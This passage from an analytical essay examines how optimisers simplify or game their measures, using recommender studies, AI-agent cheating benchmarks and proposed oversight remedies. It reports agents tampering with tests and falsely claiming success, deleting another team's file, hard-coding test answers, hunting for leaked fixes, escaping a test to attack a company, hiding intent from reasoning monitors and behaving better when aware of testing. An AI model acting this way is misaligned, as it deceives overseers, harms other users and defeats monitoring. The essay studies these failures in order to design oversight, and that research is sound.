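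Russell co-authored this paper, and his July testimony cites it for the claim about predictability. But the paper is mainly concerned with tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them. In the simulation the two probably go together, since users with identical tastes are easy to predict. The paper also states that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

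Both papers report early results from simulated users. They show that a recommender can score better by changing its users and that some training methods will produce a recommender that does this, which is more than LeCun allows for in his reply. They are not evidence that Facebook's system, or anyone else's, has changed its users in this way.

### A sleep campaign that kept people up

There is now good evidence from real users that recommendations change behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment aimed at reducing late-night use of a major short-video platform. Celebrities recorded short videos encouraging viewers to go to bed, and the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for users in the treatment group.

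Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, which left it with little data that could correct the error. The campaign made it show the videos, users watched them, and it kept recommending related videos afterwards. The researchers found support for this in the platform's logs, including differences between users who had previously seen more of this content and those who had seen less.

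If they are right, the system improved by learning what people already liked, as recommenders ordinarily do. But a week of celebrity videos may have helped create a taste as well as reveal one. Either way, the experiment varied what people saw, not how much changing them would improve the recommender's performance. It is strong evidence that recommendations change behaviour, but almost no evidence that the system was optimising for predictability.

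### Whether choices get narrower

The evidence on narrowing is more confusing. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase records to simulate shoppers and recommenders that learned from each other over time. In the simulation, individual shoppers bought a wider variety of products, but purchases overall became concentrated on fewer popular ones.

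The same group, with one more author, reached a gloomier conclusion a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The team simulated two years of choices with eight kinds of recommender, retrained every month, and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always.

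They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient across all shoppers was 0.71 if they never followed its recommendations and 0.95 if they always did. Sales of coffee, the most popular item in the team's illustration, were 36% higher when people followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. With three of the eight recommenders, shoppers' purchase histories became more than twice as similar. The effects on Last.fm were much milder.

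At the end of the two years, individuals who followed more recommendations generally still had the more varied mix. But when the team tracked each simulation month by month, they found that individual diversity fell steadily with every recommender. They concluded that the gain in the earlier comparison was illusory.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the decline appeared at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. If people who ignore the recommender narrow their choices at a similar pace, the recommender probably isn't the main cause. The simulated shoppers' own habits could be the main cause, since 40% of the items they considered on their own came from their most frequent past purchases.

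The other reason is that the measure of individual diversity includes only items a person has bought at least once. Someone who buys only coffee gets a Gini coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible. Someone who has bought coffee and tea ten times each also gets 0, but buying one jar of jam would raise their score to 0.29, which counts as less diverse. Part of the decline could therefore come from people trying new things once.

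The finding that demand concentrates on popular products doesn't have this problem, but it is about which products sell, not how varied each person's choices are. The experiments with real users that Barlacchi and colleagues review conflict on whether individuals' choices narrow. In some, recommendations led people to explore more, while in others, including a field experiment on Spotify, they reduced variety. Narrowing probably happens on some platforms and not on others.

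### Testing whether predictability pays

None of these studies tests whether a deployed system narrows people's choices because it benefits more from predictable users. To test this, an experiment would have to vary that benefit and keep everything else the same.

Context swapping suggests a way to test whether recommender systems make people easier to predict. A platform could randomly divide its users into two halves and run the same set of recommender versions in both, regularly copying the versions that got the most clicks. In one half, each version would keep the same users for six months, so it would get any extra clicks that came from lasting changes in their tastes. In the other half, the versions would move to different users every day, so most of those extra clicks would go to other versions. If users in the first half ended up more predictable than those in the second, the likely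 reason would be that versions in the first half got more clicks by changing their users.

The researchers would have to offer everyone the same choices when measuring predictability, because anyone looks predictable when offered only one kind of item. They could give everybody the same random feed for the last two weeks. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) offers a possible measure. It estimates how predictable each user is from the entropy of their choices, which is roughly how irregular those choices are. In that study, people who chose fewer obscure items tended to be more predictable. This fits the idea that narrower tastes are easier to forecast, but the study compared different people and doesn't show that anything changed them.

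Researchers would also have to count users who quit. Otherwise a recommender that drove away its least predictable users would appear to have changed the ones who stayed. Dranove and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by including heart patients who never had the operation. Here, researchers might have to pay some of the people who left to come back for the final two weeks.

Finding no difference between the halves wouldn't settle the question, because context swapping failed on the toy news site and could fail here too. Such a result would be easier to interpret if another group of users had a recommender that was penalised for shifting their tastes, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

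The main obstacle is getting platforms' permission. The sleep experiment shows that a large platform will sometimes let academics study a randomised trial, so Russell was perhaps too pessimistic about access. But that trial tested a public-spirited campaign, and a company has much less reason to allow a trial that might show its recommender manipulates people.

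## Whether AI agents change their surroundings to pass checks

An AI agent can delete files, rewrite programs and send messages, so it has many more ways to change its surroundings than a recommender system, which can only choose what people see. It might do so to satisfy a verifier, the test, program or judge that decides whether to accept its work. Researchers have run many experiments on how agents behave under such checks, mostly looking for cheating on programming tasks. The experiments that come closest to testing simplification are older and used agents that played simple games.

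### Agents rewarded for a predictable world

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for reaching situations that resembled what they had already seen. At each step, the agent uses its experience so far to estimate how likely each state of the world is. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the state it has just reached:

r = log p(s)

A state that the agent fully expected gives a reward of zero, and an unlikely one gives a large negative reward. Suppose a robot standing outdoors meets sun, rain, snow and wind equally often. It gives each a probability of 25%, so its reward is about −1.39 per step. If it builds a shelter and comes to expect the same room with 95% probability, its reward is usually about −0.05. The shelter lowers its reward at first because the inside is unfamiliar.

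The shelter is only the paper's illustration, but the agents learned similar behavior in simulation. Without any reward for playing well, they cleared rows in Tetris, shot enemies in the video game Doom and kept a simulated humanoid from sliding off a cliff. In each case, a steadier environment was also better for the agent.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise. On a map where butterflies moved at random, the agent chased and caught them, because each catch made the map more predictable. In a maze where nothing else moved, it stood still and never looked for the goal. Agents rewarded for seeking surprise left the butterflies alone and explored the maze.

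The butterflies are a very clear example of simplification. A care home manager paid for uneventful days would have the same reason to stop residents from wandering. But the researchers asked for predictability directly, whereas the care home's owners asked for fewer falls. These experiments show that a learning system can find simplifying strategies when it is rewarded for them, but not whether ordinary oversight rewards them.

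Researchers treated the agent that stood still as a problem to fix. One team set a player that minimised surprise against one that maximised it. Hugessen and colleagues let a single agent switch between the two aims, and it consistently found the goal in the maze. These experiments studied how agents can learn without being given a task. Today's agents are mostly language models that developers train on tasks with checkable results, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often today's agents simplify their surroundings.

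### Gray Swan's tests and the shared cache

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

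| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

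In one scenario, the agent's task was to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. A build cache stores ready-made software components so that programmers don't have to rebuild them. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

This is the closest any current agent came to keeping residents in chairs. The agent did free the space, so an auditor who measured the disk would have found the figure correct. But it freed the space by deleting a file that other people needed, a loss the figure didn't count. The comparison is weaker on motive, because the agent may just not have checked whether anyone needed the file. A careless agent does the same damage, but it would be as likely to delete a file when that didn't help its score.

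### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

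Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence found only in the teams' instructions, stating that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

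Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed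 the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are still relevant to an AI manager that runs many care homes, because a trick could spread between homes without the manager deliberately copying it if the agents in each home could read the others' accepted work.

### Programs that pass their tests and don't work

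Tests are normally correct but incomplete rather than faulty, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tests of this kind. Agents built 30 programs, including a simple file reader (about 1,500 lines of code) and an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but a hidden set tested the same features in combination, as a user would need them. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates, so a program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points.

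Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points. On those over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the expected answers instead of compiling anything.

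Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. The fake compiler is clearly a cheat, but a mediocre programmer can also accidentally write a program whose features work separately and fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits incompetence at least as well as gaming. Either way, the finding matters to overseers because the visible tests were least reliable on the largest programs, which nobody has time to read.

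### Searching for the answer

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied what agents do when they get stuck. Each of nine models made three attempts at each of 20 hard repairs to large open-source projects, such as the Linux kernel. The real fixes were already public, and a carelessly built test can leave copies within an agent's reach, so Gui removed the copies, cut off the network and allowed the agents only to read files.

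Nearly every model searched for the fix, typically after an honest attempt stalled. The models looked for later versions in the project's records, then in the underlying storage, and then on the rest of the machine. They seldom did this on easier problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit from training tasks that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, not their training.

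Other testers have seen the same behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports some form of cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Gui's agents couldn't simplify their surroundings because they couldn't change anything. Some OpenAI agents had more freedom in July 2026, when they escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. If anything, this made their surroundings harder for an overseer to follow.

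### Penalising what a model admits

Overseers can also look for cheating in the reasoning a model writes while working out what to do. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read this reasoning could catch agents cheating on coding tasks. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under heavy training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions.

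Anyone who judged those agents by their notes could easily have thought they had stopped cheating, and would have lost much of the evidence needed to check. The equivalent in the care home would be fining staff for each fall they record.

Not penalising a model's reasoning during training may not be enough to prevent hidden cheating. Vaid also cites newer work in which models learned to conceal their cheating even though training penalised only their final actions. The hidden cheating carried over to new tasks.

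Some concealment also occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. One agent, assigned to update a set of tests, deleted a test it couldn't get to work and said it had converted them all.

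### How many of these are simplification

The cases fall roughly into three groups: tampering with the check, doing the task too narrowly, and simplifying the environment.

| What the agents did | Described by | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a test and reported success | Zhang | Tampering with the check |
| Looked for ways to deceive a scorer | Faisal | Tampering with the check |
| Wrote code to fit a faulty test | Vaid | Doing the task too narrowly |
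| Stored the answers to the visible tests | Zhao and colleagues | Doing the task too narrowly |
| Searched for a published fix | Gui | None of the three |
| Deleted another team's file to free space | Faisal | Simplifying the environment |

Only the build cache belongs in the last group, and even that depends on treating the space as a proxy for a cache that serves all its users. The deleted test is a borderline case, since having fewer tests makes a project simpler and its checks easier to pass. But the test was part of the check, so deleting it is better described as tampering.

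None of these studies counts simplification separately, so one case in six is not an estimate of how common it is. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), for instance, built a benchmark that detects when an agent compromises a machine-learning test by changing how the score is computed or by using data that should have stayed hidden. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 unverified user complaints into categories such as test tampering (45 reports) and destructive actions (622). An agent that removed something useful to improve a metric would probably be counted under destructive actions, along with agents that wiped a folder by mistake.

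Programming tests also give agents little reason to simplify. The verifier checks only the code, so nothing else in the surroundings affects the result. Most of the benefit of making a project simpler and easier to work on would come in later tasks, after the test had ended. Fitting the code to the visible tests is usually quicker. By contrast, an agent that maintained a company's computer systems for a year, and was scored on how few alarms they raised, could remove the features that set off alarms, whether or not customers used them.

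A direct test could borrow a measure from Hugessen and colleagues. They compared the entropy, or variety, of the states an agent visited with the entropy for an agent acting at random:

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

If the random agent's world has an entropy of 4 bits and the trained agent's has 3, then f is 25%. To test whether an agent simplifies its surroundings, researchers could replace the random agent with one that does the same job without being scored, and drop the absolute value so that the sign shows whether variety rose or fell. They would also have to check whether people were better off, because low entropy can be a good result, as with a tidy Tetris board.

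### What the differences between models imply

On Gray Swan's test, the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Both faced the same scenarios, so being scored is not enough on its own to make an agent cheat. Among Google's models alone, cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Training probably explains much of this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, cheated substantially more. If training can instil the habit, developers can presumably also train models out of it, and the recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they have made progress.

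Still, a single cheating rate doesn't tell us much about a model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of around 30% for Opus 5.5 and about 10% for Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tempting situations, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark.

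Models may also behave better when they know somebody is testing them. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line mentioning that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But if they hold up, some low rates of bad behaviour on public tests will partly reflect models recognising that they are in a test.

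The wording of a test can also affect how an agent behaves. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a test of "ability" in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. After Hoang added a definition explaining that the test was about the model's own thinking, Astra never used the program in five further attempts. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a misreading that clearer instructions would prevent.

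That is encouraging for tests of coding agents, but less so for the care home. Vaid's agents had a written rule against the cheat, and Hoang could define "ability" after seeing what went wrong. An AI manager that kept residents in their chairs might not have broken any instruction, because the owners never thought to tell it that residents should keep walking.

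## Whether oversight can be designed so that simplification does not pay

The owners of the care home could add a rule that residents should keep walking, but they would soon need another rule for something else they had forgotten. A more general remedy would be to change how they score the manager, so that it gains nothing by simplifying the home. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but most would help with the chairs only under certain conditions.

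### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't change the outcome if nobody sees it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this to design a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Each time it answers, there is a small chance that its designers withhold the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

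All of the oracle's reward therefore comes from answers that nobody reads, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if its answer goes unread. In the earlier bank example, the newspaper's AI would give the chance of a run on a day when the paper printed no forecast, and would gain nothing by announcing that a run was certain.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error on withheld predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because every profitable company made 30% more than the network predicted.

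That error doesn't matter much for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted harm. The error matters more to an investor who wants to know what the profit will actually be.

The method is also slow. If the designers withhold one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about a hundred questions for each lesson. They can't put a withheld question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and take the second one's influence into account. The automatic scorer must also be able to judge the outcome, which rules out questions such as whether residents are content. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that withholds answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer, though the forecasts would presumably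 be only as good as that model.

Withholding a forecast only stops the forecast itself from influencing what happens. An AI care home manager that also writes the rotas can still make its forecasts accurate by keeping residents seated. To prevent this, the owners would have to give the forecasting to a separate system with no other job.

### Fines for dishonest forecasts

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) lets people read every forecast but adds audits. The further a forecast is from the true probability, the more likely the forecaster is to fail an audit and be fined. Chan proved that, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%, no fine added to a proper scoring rule is large enough to make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice. This is because a very small exaggeration improves the score but hardly ever fails an audit.

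Larger fines reduce the exaggeration. In an earlier example, a forecaster that should have announced 70% did best by announcing about 77%. In Chan's model, an average fine equal to the square of the error would lower the best announcement to 72.5%, and a fine five times as large would lower it to 70.7%.

Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The forecaster gets the same reward whatever happens, minus any penalty for failing an audit, so its best strategy is to be honest. A salaried expert who would be fired for lying is in roughly the same position.

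Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs some idea of the true probability and that it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm. The obvious way is to lower its reward in training, but the system would then be trained to do well on the audit, which could reward it for fooling the auditor.

### Two forecasters in competition

People often ask a forecaster what would happen under each of several options and then choose one. Suppose exercise classes would give a care home a 50% chance of meeting its target, and new handrails would give it a 25% chance. These probabilities come from an example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), where a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecaster would lead the owners to choose the classes and would expect a score of −0.69. If it claimed that the classes had only a 20% chance, the owners would choose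 the handrails, and its expected score would rise to −0.56 because the result of installing handrails is less uncertain. The owners would not discover the lie, since they would never run the classes.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome more predictable raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. If one forecaster lies about the classes, another can report the honest 50%. Owners who go by the more hopeful forecast will then choose the classes, and the honest forecaster will beat the liar by 0.22 points.

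Hudson proved that this scoring and this way of choosing give the owners the option they would most prefer and honest forecasts about it. Hudson also proved that a rule that treats all options, outcomes and forecasters alike can achieve this only if the scores add up to a constant.

In a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, models trained without a rival became very accurate about whichever option the simulated user chose, partly by influencing the choice. Their forecasts for the options as a whole got worse, and the user's results stopped improving early. Models trained against a rival avoided both problems. Competition also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. When the two rivals made different predictions, it did so faster than retraining the model where its forecasts had no influence.

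The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same facts, and nobody has shown that the method works far outside this toy setting. The method also leaves the owners to choose what the forecasters predict. If the owners ask only about falls, two honest forecasters could tell them, correctly, that keeping residents in chairs is a cheap way to prevent falls. To learn how this affects residents' mobility, the owners would also have to ask how many residents will still be walking in a year.

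### Weaker rewards

Economists made a case for flat rewards long before Chan. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work and pay for results. They argued that paying for the measured part draws workers' attention away from the rest.

One of their examples is a contractor who renovates a house. The customer can measure whether the job is on time but not how much care the contractor takes. Suppose the contractor is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat wage and will divide them however the customer likes. Let the value of the work be the square root of the product of the hours spent on speed and the hours spent on care. An even split gives √(20 × 20), or 20. With a bonus for speed, the contractor might work 50 hours but would spend them all on speed, so the value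 would be √(50 × 0), or 0.

In the model, even a tiny bonus has this effect, because the contractor doesn't mind which task they spend their hours on. Real contractors usually take some pride in their work, so the shift would be less abrupt.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in how companies pay people. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. According to the theory, this is because a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. A company manager with a large bonus for this month's sales might let the restaurant run down.

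*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI agents. A flat wage works only if the worker will do a decent job without a bonus. An AI system that learns entirely from its reward would learn nothing from a flat one. A language model that already follows instructions is more like the contractor, but the owners would depend on the habits its developers gave it. The owners might also lose real improvements. English hospitals, for example, cut their waiting times under severe pressure.

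Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, giving strong rewards to one worker whose tasks are easy to measure and weak rewards to another whose tasks aren't. The care home could score one AI system on the cost of supplies and have another plan the residents' days without being scored. Splitting fall prevention from walking would be much harder, because both concern how the same residents spend their time.

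Employers can also forbid certain actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom think rigid bureaucratic rules may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. The owners could forbid the manager to cancel walks, but only if they foresaw that the manager might do so.

### Charging for side effects

AI researchers have tried to protect things that nobody listed by charging a system for its side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the total reward

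r − βd

where r is the reward for its task, d is the size of its side effects and β sets their price. They measure side effects by what the agent has made impossible or harder to reach, compared with a baseline:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent could bring about state s from a given starting point. Suppose a care home has ten states, all of which would have stayed within reach in the baseline. After a year in chairs, the residents are too weak to stand, so the four states that involve walking are impossible and d is 0.4. Moving lunch for one day adds nothing to d if the manager can move it back and the measure ignores how long that takes.

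The effect of a penalty on change depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the penalty can reward the agent for preventing changes in its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal and could easily have left the dish alone, but it took the dish off the belt because eating sushi is irreversible and the penalty counted that as damage. A care home manager under the same penalty might try to stop a resident from moving out to live with her daughter.

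When the baseline is a world where the agent had done nothing, the customer eats the dish in both worlds, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline caused a problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues fixed both problems by comparing the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that one step.

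Doing nothing can be harmful, though. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so a penalty with this baseline wouldn't apply if the driver spilled coffee in the car. In the care home, doing nothing might mean that nobody organises the afternoon walk. The residents would then stay in their chairs in the baseline too, so the manager wouldn't be penalised for leaving them there.

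The exact calculation is practical only in tiny simulated worlds because it compares every possible state with every other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related measure. Its method allows other ways of scoring side effects and adjusts the penalty for them while the agent works, with formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks its limits.

A test with language-model agents suggests that such penalties also discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that might harm an absent team. A penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours that were traps, but it also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback on the errors an action had caused seemed to work better, because agents could keep helping in safer ways.

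### Measures that expire

A manager that runs a home for years has time to find the weak points in any fixed rule. Gasser and colleagues want overseers to expect this, and they propose three principles.

Under reflexive oversight, overseers regularly review their own measures with the people affected. They ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure, as well as whether the figure has improved. Under metrics pluralism, they keep several measures separate, because a single combined score can hide a loss behind a gain. Learning from metric decay means studying why a measure stopped working before replacing it. To force this kind of examination, every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that it expired unless somebody showed that it still worked.

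Gasser and colleagues also list signs that a measure is becoming less informative, such as a sudden rise to near-perfect scores or shrinking differences between the best performers. If an AI manager used chairs in all of its homes, the homes' fall counts might well converge in this way. The principles are sensible, and the essay gives examples of regulators moving toward them, but it offers no evidence that overseers who follow them do better.

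*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives more detail on the drawbacks of defenses against gaming. People can't easily game a secret measure, but they gradually work it out from who gets rewarded. Weighting measures randomly makes gaming less rewarding but looks unfair. Adding measures helps little if the same trick works on all of them, as when pupils cheat in every exam.

Secrecy would probably work even less well on an AI system if its overseers used the secret measure in training, because trial and error finds whatever raises the reward, even when the system has no access to the formula. The owners would have to use the secret measure only for checking, not for training.

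Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard rather than for getting the best possible figure. Judging by the trials described earlier, exercise would have cut the home's falls from 20 to about 9 or 6, so the owners could set a standard of 9 and give no extra reward for going lower. This would remove the pressure to reach 5, but chairs would still be a cheaper way to reach 9 than physiotherapy.

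### Updating the tests for coding agents

The best evidence on changing tests comes from programming. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model trained on it improves. The team wants verifiers to be scalable, faithful to what people want and hard to game, and finds that most have only two of these qualities. Automatic tests are scalable and fairly hard to game but check only a little of what people want. AI judges check more but are easier to game. Human experts are faithful and hard to game, but there aren't enough of them.

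The team first made its agents' training environments harder to cheat in. It removed later changes from each project's history, since these could contain the answer, and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. The agent then passed about 60% of its tasks overall, but only 47% when it tampered with the tests and 41% when it tampered with the software that ran them. Tampering had apparently stopped helping, although the agent may also have tampered mainly on tasks it was already failing. It still passed 72% of the time when it looked for a copy of the solution.

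The team therefore added a monitor that examined everything the agent did and lowered its reward for suspicious shortcuts. Another AI agent regularly reviewed new attempts for tricks the monitor had missed, and the team added these to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three sets of programming tasks.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
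| Passed, with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more.

These figures may overstate how well the monitor works, because the monitor also did the counting. If the agent learned a trick that the monitor couldn't recognise, the monitor would count the result as honest work. Agents in earlier experiments learned to hide their intentions from a monitor that read their reasoning. The Qwen monitor looks at actions, which are probably harder to disguise.

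The team also compared AI judges for web pages. Those that looked only at the code and screenshots gave higher marks to longer code, so models learned to write longer code. A judge that used the page in a browser didn't have this problem. In a care home, the equivalent would be asking a resident to stand up instead of reading the notes on her mobility.

### Which remedies would catch the chairs

| Remedy | Would it stop the manager keeping residents in chairs? | Main cost |
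|---|---|---|
| Withheld forecasts | No, unless the forecaster has no other control over the home | Slow learning, and some answers that nobody can use |
| Flat reward with audited forecasts | It removes the gain from predictable falls but doesn't reveal the chairs | Auditors who can estimate the true risk |
| Competing forecasters | Only if the owners ask about walking | At least two systems to run |
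| Weaker reward for few falls | Probably, if the manager has good habits already | Less pressure to prevent falls |
| Penalty for side effects | Only if the baseline includes the walks | A detailed model of the home, and less useful help |
| Measures that expire | Once a new measure covers walking | Results that are harder to compare between years |
| Monitoring of actions | Yes, if the monitor recognises the pattern | Computing power and constant updating |

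In most of these cases, somebody still has to check whether residents walk. The owners could measure that too, and some evidence suggests this helps. The US government has published quality figures for individual nursing homes since 2002. According to *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, earlier studies found that homes used physical restraints less afterwards and residents' walking improved.

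But a home can also use drugs to keep people in their chairs. By 2011, 23.9% of American nursing home residents were taking antipsychotics, which homes often used to manage the behaviour of people with dementia. *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* (Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues, 2020) reports that this fell to 14.3% by 2019, after a national campaign that included published figures and closer regulation. Some of the improvement may not be real. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* found that homes misreported both the drugs and the conditions that would justify them.

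A record that the home doesn't write is therefore safer. HHS OIG found the unreported falls in hospitals' claims for payment. Hospital claims wouldn't reveal the chairs, but the owners could pay an outside physiotherapist to visit unannounced every quarter, choose ten of the 40 residents at random, and ask them to stand up and cross the room. If half the residents could no longer do this, the chance of picking ten who could would be about 1 in 4,600. At 15 minutes per resident and an invented rate of £60 an hour, the visits would cost £600 a year. Because the test would stay the same, the owners could compare results across homes and years.

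If residents failed the test, the owners would also have to charge the manager enough to make chairs cost more than physiotherapy. They would need to follow up residents who had left, too. Otherwise the manager could improve its results by sending the weakest residents elsewhere, as some surgeons turned away the sickest patients.

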